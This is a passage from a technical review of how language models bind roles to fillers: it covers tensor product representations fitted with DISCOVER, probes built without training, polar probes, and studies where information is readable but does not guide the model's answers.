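A probe that recovers "borrower" at Jun's name does not show how the model combines Jun with the role. The model could have unrelated representations for Jun as borrower and Jun as lender, like the atomic features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, or it could build both from a single vector for Jun and a vector for each role. In the second case, what the model has learned about Jun in other roles can help with a new pairing.

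The strongest evidence for shared vectors comes from studies that express such a code as a formula, fit it to a frozen model's activations, and test it on pairings not used in the fit.

### Multiplying roles by fillers

The formula is Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation. It gives every role and every filler its own vector, multiplies each role's vector by its filler's vector, and adds the products. The product of a filler vector *f* and a role vector *r*, written *f* ⊗ *r*, is a matrix with *f*ᵢ*r*ⱼ in row *i* and column *j*.

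As a made-up example, let John = (1, 2), Mary = (3, 1), lover = (1, 0) and beloved = (1, 1). The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences. A semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix.

| Sentence | Lover's product | Beloved's product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | [1 0; 2 0] | [3 3; 1 1] | [4 3; 3 1] |
| Mary loves John | [3 0; 1 0] | [1 1; 2 2] | [4 1; 3 2] |

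The sums in the table differ between the two sentences, but adding the two name vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both.

To recover the lover, we multiply the sentence's matrix by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the lover role and 0 with the beloved role. Here that vector is (1, −1), which subtracts the matrix's second column from its first. For "John loves Mary" the result is (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is John. For "Mary loves John" it is (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1), which is Mary. The matching vector for the beloved is (0, 1), which selects the second column and gives Mary for the first sentence and John for the second. This step, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

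An activation is a list of numbers, not a matrix, and a model has no reason to keep the products in tidy rows and columns. The studies therefore allow a linear transformation on top:

*h* = *W* vec(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here vec writes the matrix out as one long list, *W* mixes its entries and *b* adds a constant. The result has one vector for who loves and another for who is loved, so it is the kind of additive code that lets readouts transfer to new combinations of lover and beloved. The products also give a prediction for a name in a role it has never filled. We can multiply the name's vector, taken from its other roles, by the role's vector, taken from its other fillers.

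However, a close fit to familiar pairings does not establish shared vectors. If the filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers, and likewise for the roles, *W* can give every pairing an unrelated vector. The formula then works as a lookup table, and its stored vectors don't help with a missing pairing.

### Fitting the formula to a network

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues fitted the formula to many frozen networks with a method they call DISCOVER. They first choose a role scheme, a rule that assigns a role to each filler in the input. DISCOVER then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's activation. To score the fit, they replace the activation with the formula's output, run the rest of the network,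 and count how often the network still gets the whole answer right.

They began with small networks trained from scratch to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the score was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3% in the other. When every letter had the same role, the fit was poor throughout, as expected for tasks that depend on order. Roles based on the neighbouring letters also did worse, although there are 729 of them and only 21 two-ended positions. The number of adjustable values therefore doesn't explain the good fits.

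The study then tested seven pretrained language models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used the activation at the full stop, the first token that can reflect the whole sentence. Because a language model doesn't normally output the sentence it has just processed, the researchers trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from that activation. On sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", this transformer reconstructed every sentence correctly, both from the real activations and from DISCOVER's approximations of them.

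The subject is always the second word in the test sentences, so the fit cannot separate grammatical role from position. When McCoy and colleagues varied the sentence structure, two-ended positions fitted much better than syntactic roles, and they conclude that the activation at the full stop mainly encodes word order. The test also uses a new transformer to read the activation. As they point out, that transformer's success does not show whether the language model itself uses the structure.

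DISCOVER's approximations sometimes worked better than the original activations. The transformer reconstructed 71% of varied sentences from the activations in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from DISCOVER's approximations of them, although it had trained only on the real activations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the activations follow the formula imperfectly and that DISCOVER supplies a clean copy. They take this as support for Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbolic systems without fully implementing them. Some gain is to be expected anyway, because DISCOVER receives the correct words and positions as input and can restore information that the model's activations have lost.

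### Pairings left out of the fit

To rule out a lookup table, McCoy and colleagues refitted DISCOVER on examples that left out certain role-filler pairings. In the letter tasks, for instance, none of these examples had C in third place. They then tested DISCOVER on inputs that contained at least one missing pairing.

The strict baseline assumes that the network stores pairings as unrelated items, but that DISCOVER still places every familiar letter correctly and identifies the leftover letters. A guess then puts *n* leftover letters in the right order with probability 1/*n*!, which is 1/2 for two missing pairings, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. Elimination always settles a single missing pairing, so only inputs with at least two can count as evidence of systematic binding.

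DISCOVER scored well above this baseline with the larger numbers of missing pairings in eleven of the twelve letter settings. The exception was the standard transformer that interleaved lists. DISCOVER did the same on all seven language models' representations at full stops, for both five-word lists and two-clause sentences. The researchers checked the test's logic on artificial networks whose codes they knew. DISCOVER extended to missing pairings when the network built pairings from shared parts and failed when it didn't.

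This is good evidence that the encodings are systematic. For a pairing it was never fitted to, the formula gives a vector close enough to the network's own to produce the right answer. But the pairings were missing only from DISCOVER's data. The language models may well have trained on them, and the other networks had. McCoy and colleagues say they withheld pairings to examine the representations, not to test whether the networks themselves behave systematically.

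### Whether GPT-OSS uses the structure

The full-stop experiments did not show whether a language model relies on the code, so the same study included further experiments on GPT-OSS alone. The model did six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. Its own accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the rest.

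The researchers fitted DISCOVER separately at each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers. They then replaced the activations for the varying part of the input, at every layer and token, and had the model generate its answer from the replacements. The best role scheme assumed that each token encodes itself and everything before it, and it used roles specific to the task. One such role was the subject noun as encoded at the object's adjective. With this scheme, accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's accuracy with its original activations.

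In this test, GPT-OSS itself processes the approximations, so the results are direct evidence of whether the model can use them. The researchers also repeated the test with pairings that were not used to fit the formula. When the input contained several of these unseen pairings, GPT-OSS did substantially better than the 1/*n*! baseline on every task except arithmetic. Its later processing can therefore work with vectors that the formula assembled from parts. This is the closest the study comes to showing systematic encoding and use in a single experiment.

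They also edited the activations. Because the formula is a sum, an experimenter can subtract the vector for one pairing and add the vector for another without changing the rest. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the edit removes "polite" as the object's adjective and adds it as the subject's. The edit succeeds if GPT-OSS then answers as if the input had been the second sentence. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

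| Edit | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Change one number in a sum | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8 |

Moving a modifier changes both its grammatical role and its position in the sentence, so the edits might work only by changing word order. A follow-up compared edits that followed sentence structure with edits that followed only word order. The structural edits usually worked and the others usually failed, so this is better evidence about grammatical roles than the full-stop results.

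Role information was also spread across tokens. Edits to only the activations at the word itself still worked almost as well for changing the word's identity, but they worked much less often for changing its role. A probe at a single token may therefore find a role that the model also encodes elsewhere.

Unlike distributed alignment search, DISCOVER fits only the activations, so its training does not reward finding a hidden pathway that happens to change the output. Its edits could still put the model into an unnatural state.

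McCoy and colleagues conclude from the edits and the missing pairings together that the structure is systematic and that models rely on it. The edits alone support a weaker claim, because subtracting one pairing's vector and adding another's would work just as well if every pairing had an unrelated vector, provided the activation was the sum of those vectors. The evidence that GPT-OSS uses shared parts therefore depends on the substitutions with missing pairings, where arithmetic is an exception. Cao and Wang's BOUNDED-RS protocol also returned *Causal-use* for role binding, but in fine-tuned T5 models.

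The study doesn't establish how networks produce these encodings or how later parts of the network process them. Most networks contain no operation that computes a tensor product. Several other schemes for binding vectors are special cases of the formula once *W* is included, so a good fit doesn't identify which of them a network uses.

### Probes built without training

If the formula describes an activation, it should also predict how to read that activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used this to write down the weights of linear probes directly. Given a fitted formula, the built probe for role *j* works as follows:

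1. It subtracts *b* from the activation and applies *W*⁺, an approximate inverse of *W*, to recover the matrix of summed products.
2. It multiplies the matrix by *u*ⱼ, the unbinding vector for role *j*, to obtain a filler vector.
3. It scores that vector against every known filler vector and chooses the filler with the highest score.

Every step before the final choice is linear, so the whole procedure reduces to one weight matrix:

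*A* = *F*(*u*ⱼᵀ ⊗ *I*)*W*⁺

*F* has one filler vector in each row, *I* is the identity matrix, and the probe's constant is −*Ab*. The probe needs no training of its own, but fitting the formula required labels for the subject, verb and object of every training sentence.

Zhang and McCoy compared built and trained probes on sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Three of their models were embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. The table gives percentage accuracy, with the trained probe first and the built probe second. Guessing would score about 1% on subjects and objects and 20% on verbs.

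| Embedding model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3 / 89.6 | 100 / 98.0 | 96.5 / 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8 / 100 | 100 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.9 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 98.3 |

The only large gaps are in ModernBERT. Zhang and McCoy also report that built probes largely match trained ones on activations at full stops in three language models, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and GPT-OSS 20B. The formula explains 64% to 74% of the variance in these activations, compared with 90% to 94% for the embedding models.

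Built probes were also nearly as accurate as trained ones on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-number sequences. Each probe identified the number at one position. Averaged over the positions, built probes were between 1.5 and 3.1 percentage points less accurate, depending on the network and task. They also tended to fail where trained probes failed. For the first position in one reversing network, the trained probe reached 58.7% accuracy and the built probe 57.3%. Yet when the researchers gave the formula's output to that network's decoder, the decoder produced 99.96% of the sequences correctly, so it could evidently use information that neither linear probe recovered.

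Zhang and McCoy suggest that probes for different roles use the same filler vectors, since one set of fitted vectors yields all the probes. Accuracy on familiar pairings cannot establish this, because a probe built from a lookup table could be just as accurate. For the embedding models, the filler vectors had 128 entries for 82 nouns and verbs, and the role vectors had four entries for three roles, which is enough for *W* to act as a lookup table.

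Their tests with missing pairings are therefore more informative, but they assess the formula, not the built probes. Given the formula's vectors for number sequences with at least one missing pairing, the recurrent networks produced the right output in 94.0% of cases on average (range 82.3% to 100%). By the 1/*n*! standard, however, sequences with only one missing pairing are weak evidence. For the embedding models, Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The formula explained 95.1% of the variance on sentences with those pairings, compared with 97.3% on familiar ones. Most of these sentences contain only one new pairing, so the familiar words account for part of that score. The obvious next step is to test readout transfer directly by running the built probes on missing pairings.

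To ask whether language models use the structure, Zhang and McCoy turned to activation patching, a form of interchange intervention. A prompt such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should lead the model to continue with "actor". Copying an activation from the same prompt about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". Instead of copying, they used the formula to calculate how the two activations should differ:

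*W*((*f*(linguist) − *f*(actor)) ⊗ *r*(subject))

Across layers and tokens, the calculated edits had almost the same effects as ordinary patches. The correlation was above 0.999 in all three language models, and the average difference was about 0.001 on the paper's effect scale. The paper's conclusion that the structure plays a causal role in behaviour is fair for the difference between one subject and another. But we would expect the same difference if the models stored an unrelated vector for each pairing, so the experiment does not show that they use shared parts.

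### Relations as distances and directions

Another line of work looks for relations in the geometry between two activations, without assuming tensor products. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave frozen language models short descriptions such as "The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher." Other descriptions covered the order of variables, the layout of objects, family trees and metro maps.

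The polar probe is a matrix *B* that maps each entity's activation into a smaller space. For entities *i* and *j*, it computes the difference

*δ*ᵢⱼ = *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)

The length of *δ* should indicate how many relations separate the two entities, so directly related entities should lie close together. Its direction should indicate the type of relation. The probe learns one reference direction for each type, such as "helps", and computes the cosine of the angle between that direction and *δ*. Swapping the two entities reverses the direction of *δ*, which distinguishes the helper from the person helped.

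The design removes some easy cues by randomizing the order of the relations in every description and the choice between equivalent wordings, such as "helps" and "is helped by". A list of all the entities in a fixed order follows each description. The probe reads the entities' activations from this list, so the distance between two entities there does not indicate how they are related.

For each domain, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 30 structures and tested it on 50 new ones. They scored it by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score was about 0.80 for whether entities are related and about 0.50 to 0.70 for the type of relation. In a randomly initialised copy of the model, both scores were near zero.

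A new structure can still contain familiar facts, such as a plane to the left of a ball, which the probe might have memorised. They therefore also tested the probe with relation wordings and entity names absent from its training. New wordings lowered the scores modestly and new names considerably more, but the scores stayed well above the random baseline. On the lending grid, a new name would add a whole column, which is a harder test of a readout than a single missing cell. These results imply that the geometry depends partly, but not entirely, on who the entities are.

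The code also weakens quickly as structures grow. For relations such as "follows" and "helps", adding two entities cut the score for relation type by more than half.

Diego-Simón and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the model uses this geometry. First, when the probe made larger errors, the correct answer tended to score lower on questions such as "Which variable is immediately greater than *y*?" They regard this as a partial diagnostic of the model's reasoning. Second, they mapped the probe's reference directions back into the model's activation space and added or subtracted them at the correct entity's token. This shifted the probability of the correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers.

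They conclude that the subspace causally affects predictions, and the steering supports that. The steering is weaker evidence than the edits to GPT-OSS, because it makes the correct answer more or less likely but doesn't test whether giving an entity a different relation changes the answer to match.

### How a systematic code can coexist with failure on new pairings

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that if networks encode roles and fillers as systematically as their findings suggest, it is puzzling that they so often fail on new pairings, as Kim and Linzen's networks did when "hedgehog" first appeared as an object.

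They propose that a network may develop the systematic code only for pairings that occur in its training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older model that stores one vector for each word. In its best-known example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". This regularity comes from training rather than from the model's design, which stores each word's vector independently. If "queen" were missing from the training text, its vector would never move into place, however regular the other vectors were.

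McCoy and colleagues leave to future work whether the same explanation applies to current networks, which are more than lookup tables. That explanation would fit all the results with missing pairings, because the target networks had probably been trained on those pairings and so could have learned to put them in the right place.

A repair test could settle the matter, using a network trained from scratch on data with known gaps. An experimenter would fit DISCOVER to the pairings the network saw in training, calculate the vector for "hedgehog" as object, and insert that vector when the network gets a hedgehog sentence wrong. If this corrected the answer, it would show that the failure was in the layers that encode the pairing.

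## Variables that can be read out but do not guide the output

A probe sometimes recovers a variable even when the model answers a question about that variable incorrectly. In the lending sentences, a probe at Jun's name might return "borrower" while the model answers that Jun was the lender. This mismatch has at least three possible explanations.

The variable may be a by-product, like verb tense in the encoders that Ravichander and colleagues trained. If the role is also a by-product, the model reaches its answer without using it, and changing the role inside the model does not change the answer.

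The test may hide the model's ability. Some models favour one of the permitted answers whatever the input, and a prompt may leave it unclear what a label such as "onlooker" covers. If the test is the problem, clearer instructions or a few examples should close most of the gap.

The later layers may lack a way to read the variable. In that case, the answer depends on the role, but those layers do not turn the role into the right word. Replacing them with something that reads the role correctly should then fix the answer. Giving them the role in a form they can use should also work.

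More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and some tests cannot distinguish them. For example, editing the role will have little effect on the answer whether the role is a by-product or the later layers cannot read it.

### Relations in technical drawings

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) tested eight frozen language models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on computer-aided design drawings. The models received each drawing as text that listed its lines, circles and other elements with their measurements. The variable was the relation between two elements: parallel, perpendicular, tangent, coincident, equal, midpoint, concentric or none. Designers had recorded these relations in the original files, but the text left them out.

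The linear probe used the activations of both elements. In the behavioural test, the model had to complete the line "Constraint(E1,E2) =", and its answer was the label whose first token had the highest probability. For each model, the probe and the behavioural test used the same 2,000 pairs of elements, with 250 pairs for each of the eight answers. The scores are macro-F1, the average of a separate F1 score for each answer, which both missed cases and false positives lower. Guessing scores about 0.125.

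| Model | Probe | Model's answers | Answers adjusted for label preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.683 | 0.095 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.699 | 0.072 | 0.142 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.691 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.709 | 0.257 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.725 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.714 | 0.028 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.141 | 0.265 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.716 | 0.129 | 0.239 |

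Several models gave one answer most of the time. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs, and OLMo-3-7B answered "no constraint" for 68.4%. To correct for such preferences, Liang and colleagues measured how probable each label was when the prompt contained no geometry, and adjusted the scores accordingly. The adjustment removed less than a third of the gap in every model (last column of the table). Four worked examples in the prompt helped Qwen2.5-3B even less, raising its score from 0.089 to 0.138. A preference for certain labels therefore explains only part of the gap.

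They then fine-tuned three of the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With only 400 labelled pairs, the models' scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Probes on the frozen models, fitted to the same pairs, scored 0.611–0.627. The models can evidently give the right labels in this answer format after a little training. But the fine-tuning may have taught them what the labels meant, connected existing information to the output, or changed the activations themselves. Liang and colleagues also note that the activations may have changed, and do not claim that fine-tuning merely redirected an unchanged representation.

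Results from the controls are mixed on whether the relation is a by-product. In the main probing test, probes scored 0.678 to 0.720 on the pretrained models and 0.475 to 0.546 on untrained copies, so training on text made the relations easier to read out. Listing the elements in a random order lowered the pretrained scores by 0.107 to 0.129, but they stayed above those of the untrained copies. However, a nonlinear classifier (gradient-boosted trees) that used only the numbers in the drawing scored 0.697, about as well as the probes. Whether two lines are parallel follows from their coordinates, so a probe can succeed on any activation that holds the geometry in a convenient form, even if the model has not worked out the relation itself.

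They also tried two interventions. In one, they added noise to the tokens of one element and then restored its original activation at a later layer. Restoring it at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that the probe depends on that element's activation, but it gives little evidence about whether the model uses the relation.

The other intervention measured changes in the model's own answers. It added the average difference between "parallel" and "no constraint" activations to both elements, to push the answer towards "parallel". Even at the greatest strength, no more than 7% of answers changed to "parallel", and random directions changed about as many. We would expect this if the relation were a by-product, but it could also be that the later layers cannot read the relation, or that the direction was a poor choice. A single average direction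 may not capture a relation that depends on two particular lines.

The test pairs came from drawings the probe had not been trained on, but its training data included all eight relations. The gap was therefore measured on new examples rather than new combinations.

### Unequal amounts of training

The probes for geometric relations had many labelled examples, while the models had none, or four at most. *Structured but Silent* has a similar difference in its comparison of probes with models' written answers about what a query requires. The variable combines three yes-or-no properties, which makes eight classes: whether the query needs outside information, whether that information needs further processing, and whether the request changes something in the world, as a booking does.

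The models were frozen, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The linear probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Separately, each model classified the same 920 queries in writing, using a prompt with definitions of the three properties and four labelled examples. The probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the queries, compared with 54.4% to 69.5% for the written answers. For Llama, the probe alone got all three right on 29.6% of the queries, and the written answer alone did on 3.6%.

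But the text-only baselines also beat the written answers. A classifier based on word counts got all three properties right for 83.3% of the queries, at least 13 points better than any of the models. Like the probes, it learned from 1,600 labelled queries, so much of the gap may come from the number of examples.

More examples are especially useful when the labels follow conventions. "Find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book one, because the label depends on the explicit verb. The prompt included this rule, and Llama's written answers about whether a request changes anything were only 1.2 points less accurate than the probe. The difference was 18.5 points for outside information, which requires a judgement about what a model already knows, so a model could answer reasonably and still disagree with the labels.

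*Structured but Silent* acknowledges that other prompts or training might bring out the right answers, so it does not rule out a hidden ability. It comes closer to ruling out that the probes' success is only a by-product of wording, because the probes for all four models beat the text classifiers on the misleadingly worded queries. But the study did not intervene on the activations, so the models may not use the information the probes recovered.

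Naming a query's requirements is also different from acting on them. A model might search the web whenever it needs current information and still put such queries in the wrong category. The models had no tools in these experiments, so the results do not show whether the probed information guides which tool a model chooses.

The test queries included 400 from subject areas left out of the training scenarios and another 200 from different benchmarks, but no new combinations, because all eight classes appeared in the probes' training data. Each property had its own probe, so leaving out one class would have been a simple way to test whether the readout transfers to an unseen combination.

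### Scores from nearly constant answers

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared activations and answers in 12 pretrained models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. Each family contributed a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a larger model. All three tasks were about how an adjective or modifier affects the meaning of a noun:

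- In AddOne, the model judges whether a sentence still follows when the adjective is dropped. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested.
- In PLANE, the model judges whether the adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
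- In COMPCOMB, the model chooses which of two words is closer in meaning to a noun. For "coat", the choice is between "trenchcoat", which is a coat, and "turncoat", which is a traitor.

For AddOne and PLANE, a linear probe predicted the correct judgement from every fifth layer. For COMPCOMB, the researchers compared activations directly instead of fitting a probe. They checked, for example, whether the activation for "coat" was more similar to that for "trenchcoat" than to that for "turncoat", using only 45 such triples. They report that these internal measures were consistently above a random baseline and varied little between versions of a model.

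The models' own scores varied much more. Weighted F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 12.6 to 78.5 on AddOne and from 33.3 to 42.7 on PLANE. Accuracy on COMPCOMB ranged from 45.2% to 95.6%. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably form compositional representations but do not consistently use them to succeed at the tasks.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that some models gave the same answer to every item. Five models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, the score a model gets by doing this when the two possible answers are equally common. Three models from different families scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which could happen in the same way if one answer is much more common than the other. If so, neither the low PLANE scores nor the high AddOne scores measure how well the models draw the inference.

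Instruction tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's score on AddOne from 77.97 to 18.01, but the probe results changed little. The tuning seems more likely to have changed how the model answers such questions than to have removed an understanding of adjectives. The scores also average two answer formats, one in which the model had to write the correct option and one in which it had to give the correct completion a higher probability than the alternative. Separate scores would help show how much the results depend on the format.

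The probe results also do not rule out the by-product explanation. In AddOne, the adjective alone often gives away the answer, as "alleged" does, so a probe could do well by detecting the adjective. A text-only baseline would have tested this, but Dhar and colleagues compared the probes only with a random baseline. The study includes no interventions, and they say it does not establish a causal link between the activations and the answers. They also report no test that held out particular adjective-noun pairings from the probe's training data, so the probe results concern new examples, not unseen pairings specifically.

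### Combining transformations after fine-tuning

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, but on a fine-tuned model. They used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B on ten sentence transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one or a statement into a question. A letter in the prompt named each transformation, as in "Transform (A)".

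The training data also included pairs of transformations. For example, "The artist applied the makeup" becomes "The makeup was applied by the artist" and then "Was the makeup applied by the artist?" Two pairs, A with C and H with E, were missing from the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Exact match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|
| Single transformation | 96.40 | 98.80 |
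| Familiar pair, with the intermediate sentence | 82.74 | 84.56 |
| New pair, with the intermediate sentence | 4.92 | 9.85 |
| Familiar pair, without the intermediate sentence | 0.00 | 86.95 |
| New pair, without the intermediate sentence | 0.00 | 45.83 |

The loose match requires the answer to share at least 80% of its words with the correct sentence, in any order. It is a poor test of these transformations because many of them mainly change word order. For example, "She can swim" and "Can she swim?" contain the same words.

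Without the intermediate sentence, the model never produced an exact match even on familiar pairs, so it may not have failed on new pairs because they were new. In the two rows with the intermediate sentence, exact matches fell from 82.74% on familiar pairs to 4.92% on new ones. The model had already learned the task's format and was almost always right on single transformations, so general unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the fall. But the combination of letters in the prompt was also new, and the model may have failed to interpret it. In addition, two pairs are a small sample, and some transformations are harder to combine than others.

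For each transformation, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separated it from the other nine. They report near-perfect separation, but they measured it only on single transformations, which the model handled well. The study therefore doesn't show that the transformations were readable when the model failed to combine them. If the probed prompts named the transformation by its letter, the direction might detect only the letter.

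Chen, Miller and colleagues also switched off individual parts of the network, again only for single transformations, to see which contributed to the output. They did not edit the directions that separated the transformations, so those directions could still be by-products that do not guide the output. It is also unknown whether later layers could read them on new pairs. Fitting a probe on familiar pairs and testing it on new ones would show whether the information was still readable on the new pairs.

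### A bottleneck that extracts the right variable

An earlier experiment gives much clearer evidence about the later layers. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on tasks where they knew both the hidden variable and the correct way to use it. In the simplest task, each set of examples follows the rule

*y* = *z* · *x*

where *x* is a list of numbers and *z* is a list of weights that stays the same within the set. The network gets several examples of *x* and *y*, then a new *x*, and must predict its *y*. It could work out *z* and apply the rule. But it could also find the examples most similar to the new *x* and use their answers, without working out *z* at all.

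To discourage the second approach, they divided the network in two. One part summarised the examples in a short vector. The other part received only this vector and the new *x*, so it couldn't compare the new *x* with the examples directly. In most tasks, a linear readout recovered the hidden variable accurately from the vector, although the network never received the variable's value during training. The main exceptions were some nonlinear regression and classification tasks.

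The divided network also used the hidden variable to make its predictions. When the researchers edited the short vector with distributed alignment search, the predictions changed to match the new value. The same method did not work on an ordinary transformer.

Even so, the divided network generalised no better than the ordinary one. On regression tasks, both made much larger errors when the new values of *x* were three times as spread out as in training, and the ordinary network did slightly better. To find out why, Mittal and colleagues tried two changes to the divided network. Adding a training signal that pushed the short vector towards the true variable barely helped. Replacing the prediction part with the correct formula, such as *z* · *x*, largely solved most of the tasks. The short vector therefore contained the right variable, but the prediction part had learned to use it only for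 values of *x* like those in training. Nonlinear regression was an exception, probably because the variable was too hard to infer from the examples.

The network had been trained to give exactly this kind of output, so the answer format cannot explain the failure. But the test used more extreme inputs, not new combinations. The study tested new combinations separately, with visual pattern puzzles, a game about mixing potions, and data on switching off genes. The hidden variable in each task had several parts, and the test used combinations of parts that were missing from training. Both kinds of network did fairly well, and the bottleneck gave no advantage. The transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained comes closer to a failure to compose.

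### Readable before it is usable

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar problem in 16 pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, using short Python programs. The variable was the program's result, always a single digit, so the study tested a readable answer rather than a role or relation. The test programs were new examples, but not held-out combinations.

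At each layer, the researchers used a linear probe to try to recover the answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt. In a second test, they copied the same activation into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, then ran the model's remaining layers. They also ran that prompt without the copied activation and subtracted the resulting scores to remove any preference for certain digits. If the model then favoured the correct digit, its later layers could evidently use the activation without access to the program.

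In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the most closely studied model, the probe could recover the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model's own layers could use it. That gap is about 38% of the model's depth, and the average ranged from 24% to 42% across the 16 models. These figures depend on the first layer at which each test gives the correct answer, and with only ten possible digits, a test could sometimes be correct by luck. As a partial safeguard, the probe could also return "no readable digit". The main findings also held when a test had to be correct at two or three layers in a row.

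In some programs that the model got wrong, a probe could read the correct answer from the model's activations, but the model did not use it to produce its output. The researchers took the activation from the first layer where the probe succeeded and inserted it into one of the last few layers. Depending on the type of program, this produced the correct answer in 22% to 38% of the cases where the late layers had not settled on any digit. The same procedure preserved 84% to 100% of the answers that were already correct. In the cases it corrected, the last layers could use the early activation, but the layers in between had not passed the information on in a usable form. In the remaining cases, the activation may have needed more processing, or the probe may have recovered something the model could not use.

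Chen, Guo and colleagues also compared programs that used loops with versions that listed the same steps one by one. The answer became readable at about the same depth in both, but was less likely to become usable without loops. In one group of programs, they copied the outputs of two late feedforward blocks, which process each token separately, from the loop version into the version without loops. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying the output of one such block from an unrelated program corrected none.

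In some programs that ended in a wrong answer, the model never reached a usable answer. In others, it reached one and then lost it in later layers. Reinserting the earlier activation restored the correct answer in an average of 47.8% of the cases where it had been lost. The mix of failures depended on the task. When programs had three levels of function calls instead of one, the share of cases that never reached a usable answer and did not settle on any digit rose from 19.1% to 57.4%. When programs had four arithmetic steps instead of two, the share that reached a usable answer and then lost it rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. In both comparisons, the probe could first read the answer at about the same depth in the easy and hard programs.

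## Functions and skills that work alone but fail together

A model may recall a fact when asked for it directly, but fail to use it as a step towards another answer. To work out when the singer of "Heartbreak Hotel" was born, for example, a model has to find the singer, Elvis Presley, and then his birth year, 1935. If *x* is the song, *f* maps songs to singers and *g* maps people to birth years, the answer is *g*(*f*(*x*)). The singer, *z* = *f*(*x*), is the intermediate value. Two-step recall means getting from *x* to *g*(*f*(*x*)) without writing *z* down.

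Press and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 models often answered two questions correctly on their own but got the question combining them wrong, which they called the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for this gap in newer models, using 18 tasks including factual recall, arithmetic and translation. Each prompt gave ten examples with only the input and the final answer, such as a song title followed by a year. They measured the gap as the share of wrong combined answers among cases where the model got each individual step right. For a frozen Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task.

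They then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini, which reasons in writing first | 49% → 18% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. Some errors may come from the prompts, which never described the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

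### Two routes to the same answer

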